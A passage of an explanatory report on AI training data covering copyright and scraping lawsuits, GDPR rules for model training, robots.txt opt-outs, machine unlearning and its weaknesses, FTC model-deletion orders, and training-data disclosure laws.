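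In the Munich case, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store particular texts. The court held that the models contained copies because people could retrieve the lyrics from them, even though the information was spread across many weights. EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has objected. The court ruled that this exception does not cover lasting copies inside a model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, although users had written the prompts. OpenAI could still appeal.

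In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any of it had happened in Britain. It then argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's images. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about watermarks in some generated images, and later received permission to appeal the ruling on copies.

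The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they seem because the evidence was different. GEMA could point to nine lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, whereas Getty argued that the whole model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had trained it. Research on extraction suggests that whether a model contains a copy should depend on the work. A model may contain most of a famous novel but nothing recognizable from a race report that appeared once. The developer still can't distribute the weights without also distributing any works the model has memorized.

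### Website terms and Reddit v. Anthropic

A website's owner may be able to sue over scraping even if other people own the copyright in the site's contents. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts, but Reddit's user agreement bans scraping for commercial use. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Reddit alleged that Anthropic had tried to access the site's data more than 100,000 times since July 2024 (Claims Journal, 2025). Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

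Reddit made five claims:

- Anthropic broke the user agreement.
- It interfered with Reddit's agreements with its users, including promises about their privacy.
- It competed unfairly.
- It unjustly profited from Reddit's data.
- It trespassed on Reddit's servers.

Anthropic's main defense against Reddit's scraping lawsuit is preemption, the principle that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are in substance about copying. A state claim survives if it requires something more than copying, such as a broken promise. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes an intellectual property lawyer who thinks Reddit avoided a copyright claim because it would be harder to prove.

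Anthropic moved the case to federal court, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back on March 30, 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), she found that all five claims involved conduct beyond copying, such as bypassing technical safeguards or interfering with users' privacy rights.

In September 2026, a judge largely rejected Anthropic's request to dismiss the case. The ruling almost certainly came from the state court, although National Law Review (2026) attributes it to the federal court. The case had been back in the state court since the spring, and Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that Judge Harold E. Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court heard arguments on the request in August. The request was also a demurrer, which California courts use but federal courts do not.

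Reddit's contract, interference and unfair competition claims against Anthropic survived. Anthropic had some success against the unjust profit and trespass claims, but Reddit may rewrite them. In California, a trespass claim of this kind generally requires harm to the computers. If the alleged attempts were spread evenly over 11 months, they came to about 300 a day, which would add little load to a site of Reddit's size.

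The ruling also relied on a statement by Claude that it did not know whether data scraped from Reddit's users had been deleted. This is weak evidence about what Anthropic did, because a model doesn't normally have access to its developer's deletion records. But at this stage the judge had to decide only whether Reddit's allegations would support a claim if they were true, and Reddit still has to prove them.

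Other judges may disagree about preemption. In 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed a similar lawsuit by the social network X against the data company Bright Data. He was concerned that X's terms created a private copyright system for posts that its users owned. Anthropic can reasonably argue that fair use would mean little if every website could ban it in its terms. Reddit's best reply is the privacy argument that it cannot fully honor a user's request to delete a post if a scraper keeps a copy. A duty to respect deleted posts looks much less like copyright than a ban on all commercial copying does.

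The running club would have a weaker case if its terms were only in small print at the bottom of the page. US courts are more willing to enforce terms that someone has clicked to accept or clearly knew about. Reddit says that Anthropic continued after Reddit told the company it had no permission.

### The legitimate-interest test in Europe

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a legal basis for using personal data, even if the data are public. Consent is one basis, but a developer can't realistically ask everyone mentioned in billions of web pages. Developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, which allows some uses without consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains how this applies to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Regulators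 have to take the opinion into account but decide each case on its facts.

The test has three steps, and the developer has to pass all of them:

1. **Purpose.** The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, but a vague plan to use the data for something later would not.
2. **Necessity.** Using the data must serve that purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The amount of personal data must also be proportionate.
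3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The organizer's phone number probably fails the necessity test. A developer may need many race reports to teach a model how people write about running, but the model can learn this just as well if software replaces the phone numbers with placeholders. The organizer's name is a harder case, because software that removed every name would also remove the names of election winners and authors.

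The balance depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. Regulators may consider whether the data were public, where the developer got them, the person's relationship with the developer and whether the person knows that the data are online. The organizer published the number so that runners could call, and may not have expected an AI company to collect it. Chatbot users are easier to inform because they deal with the company directly. The runner whose heart condition the organizer described to a chatbot has no such relationship with the company and probably doesn't know that it has her data.

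If the balance goes against developers, they can try to change it by adding extra protections, such as avoiding websites likely to contain sensitive details. Measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra.

### Meta's use of European posts

Meta's plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU shows how a court can apply these steps. Meta had paused an earlier version of the plan in 2024 after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns. In 2025, a German consumer organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order to stop the new version. The court refused on May 23, and Meta began using the data a few days later.

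The court accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose. It also accepted that the processing was necessary, because Meta needed a large amount of data, nobody could reliably anonymize it all, and no less intrusive method would work as well. In balancing the interests involved, it gave weight to Meta's use of public posts only, its removal of some direct identifiers, and its notices to users, who could object or make their posts private.

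The reasoning on necessity is the most debatable. Meta clearly benefits from more European text, but this doesn't prove that it needs every public post by every adult who has not objected. A developer could train small models on different amounts of this text and measure how much they improve. If the improvement nearly stopped after a tenth of the posts, it would be hard to call the rest necessary.

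The notices also did little for non-users who appeared in someone else's post. A person who wrote a public comment in 2012 could not have expected this use, though they could object later if they saw the notice. The Cologne ruling was a preliminary assessment in an urgent case, so it does not settle whether all training on public posts is lawful.

### Sensitive data and the proposal to change the rules

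The GDPR has stricter rules for data about matters such as health, religion, sexuality and political opinions. Developers who rely on legitimate interest to use such data must also qualify for an exception, for example that the person deliberately made the information public. Medical details on a public page may not meet that condition, since someone else may have posted them.

The EU's highest court made this especially difficult for web scraping in a 2023 case about Meta. It ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. Any large web corpus almost certainly contains such an item, so regulators could prohibit most general web scraping in the EU if they applied the rule strictly. The EDPB noted the ruling but did not analyze how it applies to AI training.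 The Cologne court avoided this result by reading the ban narrowly for other people's data in users' posts, but another court may not.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR to deal with this problem. The proposal would:

- confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, subject to the balance of interests and a right to object;
- allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in training data if developers try to avoid collecting them and remove those they find, or prevent the model from revealing them if removal would take disproportionate effort;
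- narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person.

The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the national governments. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged them to reject the narrower definition.

The exception for leftover sensitive data is the most useful part, because no developer can promise that a web corpus contains none. But it should require developers to measure how much their filters miss. Otherwise, a developer with a poor filter could find little sensitive data and so have little to remove.

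### When a model is anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers would like regulators to treat finished models as anonymous. The EDPB decided that a model trained on personal data sometimes qualifies and sometimes does not. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, cannot be anonymous. For other models, two probabilities both have to be insignificant:

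- the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- the probability that a user would get such data from the model's answers, whether or not the user was trying to.

Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The board gives no number for "insignificant", which is a serious gap given the scale of a popular chatbot. If a model revealed someone's private details once in every 100 million answers, most tests would never detect it. But at that rate, if ChatGPT answered 18 billion messages a week, it would reveal private details 180 times.

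Developers can support a claim that a model is anonymous by showing that they removed personal data before training, that extraction attacks failed, or that they used differential privacy. Google could make a much stronger case for VaultGemma than a developer could for a model trained only to refuse requests for phone numbers, but Google would still have to consider people whose details appear many times in the training data.

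The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *Unboxing the EDPB Opinion on AI Models* (2024) that the board set a high bar and left some of the most pressing questions open, so national regulators could reach different answers. The firm also thinks more concrete answers would have been unwise while the technology was changing so quickly. This is fair, but regulators could at least agree on standard extraction tests and update them as attacks improve.

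### Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully

Most companies that use AI build on another developer's model, so they also need to know whether unlawful training makes their own use unlawful. This depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data.

If it does, a company that deploys someone else's model has to make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation, and it should be more thorough for riskier uses. A hospital choosing a model to summarize patients' records should ask more questions than a shop choosing one to write product descriptions. Both may struggle to get answers, because most developers disclose little about their training data.

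When a developer deploys a model it trained unlawfully, regulators decide case by case how far the training affects the later use. They can impose fines, temporarily restrict the use or order the developer to erase unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully but has made it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the earlier violation should not make its later use unlawful. The GDPR still protects any personal data that users type into the product. This rule gives developers a good reason to prevent leaks of personal data, but it also lets them keep models they trained unlawfully. Regulators can reduce that advantage by fining the original violation heavily enough.

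### How slowly enforcement can work

The British case against Clearview AI shows how long it can take to enforce these rules against a foreign company. The American company copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks to build a face-recognition service for the police and other government agencies. In May 2022, Britain's privacy regulator, which enforces a law still close to the GDPR, fined Clearview more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK.

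Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023. It held that British law did not cover the service because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The regulator appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

The regulator won an important point, because companies abroad cannot assume they may freely scrape photographs of people in Britain. But the tribunals took more than three years to decide whether the regulator could act. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time, and nobody can recall the weights of an open model once people have downloaded them.

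## Opt-outs, deletion requests and machine unlearning

The running club's organizer may not want AI companies to have the phone number in the race report. The organizer can object before a crawler copies the page, after the page enters a training corpus, or after a company trains a model on it. The later the objection comes, the less a developer can do about it.

### Refusing before collection

Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. They can write one rule for all crawlers or separate rules for particular ones, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. The engineer Martijn Koster proposed the format about 30 years ago. *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* (Hingle and Knodel, 2025) describes it as a voluntary protocol that was never meant to be a security tool or a legal framework.

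Robots.txt rules specify which crawlers may visit which pages, but not what anyone may do with the text afterwards. An owner who blocks CCBot to prevent AI training also keeps the site out of Common Crawl's archive, which researchers use for many other purposes. Blocking every crawler would also keep out search engines, which most owners want to attract.

A robots.txt file also applies to a website, not to a person. The club can block crawlers from its own site, but not from the local news site that reposted the race report. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI acknowledged that many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. Copied text carries no opt-out label, but photographers can partly solve this problem by putting one inside an image file. According to *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a page from the news industry standards body IPTC, these labels stay with the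 image when someone copies it.

### How many websites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains found in all three corpora. The researchers used an internet archive to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

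"Consent in Crisis" counted text as restricted if its website completely blocked a crawler from at least one of seven organizations. The restricted share of the full corpora rose from about 1 percent of tokens in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose in a year from less than 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the corpus. News sites changed the most, from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

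The increase began just after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, which gave site owners specific names to block. Some owners may have objected earlier but had no practical way to say so. The table shows how much of the text from C4's largest sources was on sites that blocked each crawler in April 2024.

| Crawler's operator | Tokens on sites that block it (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9 |
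| Anthropic | 13.3 |
| Common Crawl | 13.3 |
| Google, for AI | 9.8 |
| Cohere | 4.9 |
| Meta | 4.1 |
| Internet Archive | 3.2 |
| Google, for search | 1.0 |

Site owners probably blocked the companies they had heard of, since it is unlikely that so many object to OpenAI but are happy for Cohere to use their text. The headline figures overstate what any one developer would lose by complying, because a site that blocks only OpenAI counts as restricted.

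Owners objected far more often in their terms of service. About 45 percent of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restrict crawling, though this figure is rougher because Longpre and colleagues classified the terms with software. A site's terms and its robots.txt file often conflicted, and most crawlers do not act on terms.

Complying with opt-outs also has a drawback. If crawlers respected every robots.txt file, new corpora would contain less news and discussion, and a larger share of their text would come from shops and organizations describing themselves.

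Many of these refusals also came too late. C4 dates from April 2019, four years before GPTBot existed. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines the robots.txt files of websites in CommonPool, the dataset of captioned images in which auditors found passports and job applications. CommonPool comes from Common Crawl, which respects robots.txt, yet 353,000 of the files contained rules for Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers suspect that owners added these rules after Common Crawl had archived their pages.

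### Whether crawlers comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) varied the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and studied whether 130 bots that identified themselves complied over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The study covers only one institution. Bots that hide their identity are harder to assess, and their operators have little reason to comply more.

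A newer dispute concerns AI assistants that open a page because a user asked for it. Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks* describes a complaint by SPUR, a group of news publishers. SPUR points out that documentation from Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity allows their assistants to bypass robots.txt on the grounds that a person made the request. Anthropic says its assistant respects the file. The assistants open these pages to answer questions, not to collect training data, but a site owner who blocked a company's crawlers would probably not expect the exception.

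### A shared signal for AI training

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a way for owners to refuse particular uses of their content instead of particular crawlers. Its AI Preferences working group planned to finish in August 2025. According to a presentation to the IETF, strong disagreements led the group to move its target to August 2026. By March 2026, the group had removed many of the contested terms from its vocabulary.

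The August 2026 version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two uses, AI training and search. An owner can allow or disallow each one, and if two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. The definition of AI training covers only models that generate content, so a developer could respect a refusal and still use the page to train a quality classifier. The draft also leaves open what developers should assume when an owner has stated no preference, and the group has not yet agreed on its text.

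On October 30, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a simpler design. Anthropic's Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes an ordinary robots.txt rule with a special name that every participating company would recognize. For example, the running club could refuse training on its race reports with two lines:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
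Disallow: /race-reports/
```

Anthropic has started working to support the rule, and OpenAI plans to follow within months. Microsoft plans to start on February 1, 2027, and Google early that year. Meta welcomed the signal but has not committed to it.

Alissa Cooper notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the draft has no official status at the IETF but could become the standard in practice because large companies support it. SPUR objects, and its technical lead told Digiday that the companies were using their combined influence to force through an unreviewed draft. In Europe, support for the signal may be more than voluntary, because most of the largest American and European developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respecting machine-readable preferences.

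The signal will save owners work, but it has two weaknesses. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* explains that a site without the new rule has expressed no preference, even if its robots.txt file has a general rule for all crawlers. That includes every site that existed when Kelley published the draft. The companies also interpret the rule differently. Google will normally also apply it to grounding, which means using a page to help answer a question in its Gemini app, while Microsoft gives owners a separate setting for grounding.

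The signal does not force a company to comply or let an owner check whether it did. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, excludes technical enforcement and auditing of AI training from the group's work.

### Deleting a page from the corpus

If a crawler has already copied the page, a developer can still delete it before training. This prevents the model from learning from that copy, but the developer has to find the other copies too.

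A search for the organizer's number can miss copies, because people write phone numbers with spaces, hyphens, brackets or a country code, and the number may also be in a scanned poster. Deduplication will have removed identical pages, but it may have kept the news site's version and every other race report with the number at the bottom. Deleting nine pages out of ten makes memorization less likely but leaves the number in the corpus.

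The same text also usually appears in more than one corpus. The *New York Times* and several Danish media organizations asked Common Crawl to remove their articles from past crawls, and Hingle and Knodel reported in April 2025 that Common Crawl planned to comply. Its director warned that such removals threaten the open web. Even if Common Crawl removed every article, the articles would remain in FineWeb, Dolma and any other corpus already built from those crawls.

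To keep the number out of future crawls, the developer also has to keep a record of it. The record can be a hash instead of the number itself, but the developer needs to combine the number with a secret key before hashing it. Otherwise, a computer could quickly hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and find the match.

For whole websites, developers can apply current robots.txt rules to old crawls, as the Apertus project did. Owners who objected after an archive had copied their pages would then get most of what they wanted without contacting each developer.

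### Exact unlearning

Once a company has trained a model, deleting a page from the corpus leaves the weights unchanged. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the page, but this is far too expensive for each request. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result at lower cost.

Exact unlearning limits how much of a system needs retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2021) proposes dividing the training data into parts called shards, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. With 20 equal shards, deleting one page means retraining one model, or 5 percent of the system. The method also saves copies of each model during training, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the model trained on the deleted page.

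The saving disappears when many people make requests. If the deleted pages are scattered at random, the average number of shards that *n* deletions affect is

20 × (1 − (19/20)^n).

| Deleted pages | Shards affected, on average | Share of the system to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

A developer that collected 100 requests and handled them together would have to retrain nearly everything once, while handling them one at a time would take as much computation as five complete training runs. Even one person's request can require retraining many shards, because a phone number on ten race reports would probably be in about eight of them.

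Sharding also works poorly for large language models. If a company split a corpus of 32 trillion tokens into 20 shards, each model would learn from only 1.6 trillion, and the company would have to run all 20 models to produce each answer. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute, describes a more practical design. Each data owner trains a separate module that works with a shared public model, and anyone running the system can later leave that module out without retraining. This could work well for a publisher that withdraws its whole archive, but it does not help someone whose number is in the shared model's data.

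### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on certain text. The developer collects a forget set, which contains the text to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and makes the forget set less probable. Used alone, it can ruin the model, because there is always a way to make the text less probable still. Many methods therefore minimize a combined loss,

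L = α × L_retain + γ × L_forget.

The first term is high when the model predicts the retain set badly, and the second is high when it can still produce the forget set. The developer chooses α and γ to balance them. Negative preference optimization, a widely used method, also makes smaller changes to the model once it is unlikely to produce the unwanted text.

These methods mainly change what a model outputs, so the knowledge may survive in its internal representations. Other methods, such as RMU, change the representations directly. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text toward a random direction. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adds a third term to the loss that moves the representation of each passage to be forgotten closer to that of its paraphrase and further from those of the text to be retained. As in Li and colleagues'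 work on toxicity, less entanglement between the two kinds of text should mean less damage to the model's other abilities.

Researchers test these methods on a few standard benchmarks. TOFU teaches a model facts about 200 invented authors and then has it forget some of them. The model could not have learned these facts elsewhere, so researchers can compare the result with a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter books. It tests whether a model still reproduces passages or answers questions about them, and whether an outsider can tell that they were in the training data. A model that assigns deleted text a suspiciously low probability fails this last test, because the low probability suggests that the text was in the training data. WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues used, can also measure unlearning.

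Tang and Khanna added their term to five existing methods and improved the overall score in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. The term worked best when added to SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization. On the MUSE news test, it raised SimNPO's score from 0.461 to 0.572. On TOFU, the combination scored 0.813 with an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.774 for the best method without the new term. These results are good evidence that separating representations helps. But TOFU models learn about the invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning, which is quite different from learning a phone number among trillions of tokens in pre-training.

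### How easily removed knowledge returns

A model that has really lost some knowledge should have to relearn it from scratch. Tang and Khanna found that a model unlearned with SimNPO recovered more than half of what it had lost after only 32 steps of further training. For example, a recovery of this size would bring a model whose accuracy had fallen from 90 to 30 percent back above 60 percent. Their own method made recovery harder.

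Further training on the forgotten text could teach it to the model again, so testing unlearning this way may exaggerate how much survived. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the removed facts must still have been in the weights.

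Knowledge can even return without further training. People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper computers. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models retained 21 percent of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83 percent after rounding to four bits per weight. Unlearning had changed many weights so slightly that rounding could undo the change.

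These results and the collapse of circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that approximate unlearning usually hides knowledge more than it removes it. This may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and controls who can fine-tune the model, but it is weak protection for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can round or fine-tune.

Unlearning the organizer's number may not be worth attempting. If the number appeared on only one page, the model probably never memorized it, so a developer should first test whether it did. To unlearn the number, the developer would have to use it in training again and keep it long enough to check the result. Blocking the number in the model's output is simpler, but it doesn't change the weights.

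### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can also order a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first did this in 2019. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC required Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

The 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, shows how such an order works. The app had a face recognition feature called Friends. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, when it was on by default and users could not turn it off. Everalbum also allegedly promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The FTC said the company used faces from users' photos to develop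 technology it sold to other businesses.

Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It had to delete the photos from deactivated accounts and get express consent before using face recognition on people's photos. Within 90 days, it also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed wholly or partly with the improperly obtained data. If it had deleted only the photos, it would have kept most of their value in the models. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* notes that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement to destroy the models a "course correction", because the FTC had previously let companies keep technology built with such data.

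The order was practical because it covered one company's face-recognition technology. A company could also easily delete a general model that it runs on its own computers, but deciding what else such an order covered would be much harder. Taken literally, "wholly or partly" would require deleting a model if even one of the billions of pages used to train it was improperly obtained. It could also cover later models trained on the first model's output. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra, so an order to delete the older model might also cover the newer one.

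Regulators cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. In its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC required the company to tell third parties to delete any images they had received from its face-recognition system, along with any algorithms built with those images. This can work when a company knows who has its data. But the developer of an open-weight model usually does not know who has copies, and many of those people may be outside the United States.

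The FTC may also use this remedy less often in future. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador said deleting data and algorithms was "viewed as the more extreme measures". For a general model, a more realistic remedy may be to order the company to stop distributing it by a fixed date and train its replacement without the data. That would still be a serious penalty and would give developers a reason to check their data before release, when they can still withdraw every copy.

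### What a developer can promise

A developer that receives the organizer's request can truthfully promise to keep its own crawler away from the club's page, delete the copies it finds and search new data for the number before each training run. It should tell the organizer which forms of the number it searched for and how many copies it found. It cannot promise that no copy remains on another website or in another company's corpus.

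The developer can promise to test whether a model it has already trained outputs the number, and to block the number in the developer's own products. If 300 attempts with a realistic prompt never produce the number, the organizer can be fairly confident that the chance of it appearing is below 1 percent per attempt for that prompt. The developer can also give a date for retiring the model and say whether it will train the replacement from scratch on the corrected corpus.

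The developer should not claim to have removed the organizer's data from the model unless it has retrained every part of the system that learned from the pages containing that data. If it has published the weights, it should also tell the organizer that it cannot change the copies other people have downloaded.

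## Documenting the data and testing the model before release

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patients' records. Nobody at the hospital has read the training data, and nobody at the company that built the model has read more than a small part of it. The hospital can ask for documents that describe the data and can test the model. But the documents contain only what the company chose or had to disclose, and the tests cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try.

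### Datasheets and model cards

Electronic components usually come with a datasheet that lists their operating limits and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for training data. It gives a dataset's creators questions to answer about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to accompany the finished model. A model card describes the model's intended uses and gives its test results separately for different groups of people.

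Datasheets work best for datasets that someone can inspect. One question on a datasheet is whether the data might include confidential information. For a large web corpus the answer is almost certainly yes, so a buyer learns very little. A more useful answer would include an estimate of how much confidential information the corpus contains, based on a sample that people have labeled, and how often the filters miss it.

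### What the EU and California require

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". Slaughter and May's *Just in time* says developers must publish the summary by the time they put the model on the EU market, and the EU's AI Office can enforce the rule from August 2, 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

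California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to generative AI that Californians can use. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The table compares what the two laws require with what a researcher would want to know.

| Researcher's question | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
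| Which websites did the text come from? | The top 10% of scraped domains by size, or fewer for small companies | Sources or owners of the datasets, in summary |
| How much text is there? | A broad range | A range or an estimate |
| Does it include personal data? | Whether the developer used its own users' data | Yes or no |
| How did the developer clean it? | Steps to remove illegal content | Whether it cleaned the data, and why |
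| How much did the filters miss? | Not required | Not required |
| How many copies of a document remain? | Not required | Not required |

OpenAI's EU summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data names Common Crawl and the company's own crawler. This helps publishers decide which crawlers to block, but it doesn't show researchers which pages the model trained on, because filtering removes most of what a crawler collects. Dolma 3, for example, used text from only one in 80 of its Common Crawl documents. The EU's ranges for dataset size are also broad. The highest range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Kimi K2's corpus and DeepSeek-V4's, which is twice as large.

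QuillBot acknowledges that its data may include personal information. This answers one of the twelve questions in the California law, but almost any company that trains on web text could say the same. The hospital would learn much more from an estimate of how many medical letters remain in each million documents, but neither law requires one.

The summaries are still useful because they show whether a company trains on its users' data and which large websites it scraped. They don't help the running club's organizer, whose website is far too small for the EU list. A developer could let people like the organizer search the corpus for their own domain or phone number. For a hospital, it could let an independent auditor search the corpus confidentially and report the results.

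### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Twelve of the criteria concern how a company acquired its data, and five concern the data themselves, such as their size, languages and subjects. The table shows what percentage of the criteria in each group some of the companies met.

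| Company | Acquiring the data (%) | Properties of the data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs | 92 | 0 |
| Writer | 58 | 40 |
| Google | 33 | 0 |
| Meta | 33 | 20 |
| Anthropic | 25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 |

Eight companies met none of the index's five criteria on the properties of their data. AI21 Labs disclosed almost everything about where it got its data but nothing about what the data contained. Model cards often don't supply this missing information, because six companies disclosed nothing the index covers about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

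The fall in the average is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the criteria, made others stricter and added companies that had not taken part before. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 a year earlier, and companies that do so tend to score higher. The low scores on data are more convincing because companies scored poorly on data in all three editions of the index. Wan and colleagues also assessed models from before the EU's disclosure rule took effect, so the next edition will be a better test of whether the law makes a difference.

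### Why developers keep their data secret

Developers most often object on competitive grounds. In December 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

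Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* (2026) points out that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional. xAI then asked the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to reverse him, calling his decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July, the Knight Institute filed a brief with the appeals court supporting greater transparency, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws let people make informed choices. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the campaign group CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic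 were already working to comply.

The competition argument is strong for the details of a filter or the exact mixture of sources, which a company may have spent millions of dollars working out. It is much weaker for a high-level summary, since competitors already know that everyone uses Common Crawl. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, though IBM probably has less to lose than companies competing to build the most capable model.

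Wan and colleagues say that copyright cases also discourage developers from describing their training data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books makes this caution understandable, but fear of lawsuits is a poor reason for the law to permit secrecy, because secrecy protects companies from the people whose rights disclosure is meant to protect.

The third concern is that disclosure could help attackers. An exact list of the websites a model trains on would help someone who wants to poison it, especially if some of the domain names are about to expire. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the exact list only to auditors. The risk doesn't justify withholding the total size of the corpus or the error rates for personal data, which would be of little use to an attacker.

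### Measuring memorization with canaries

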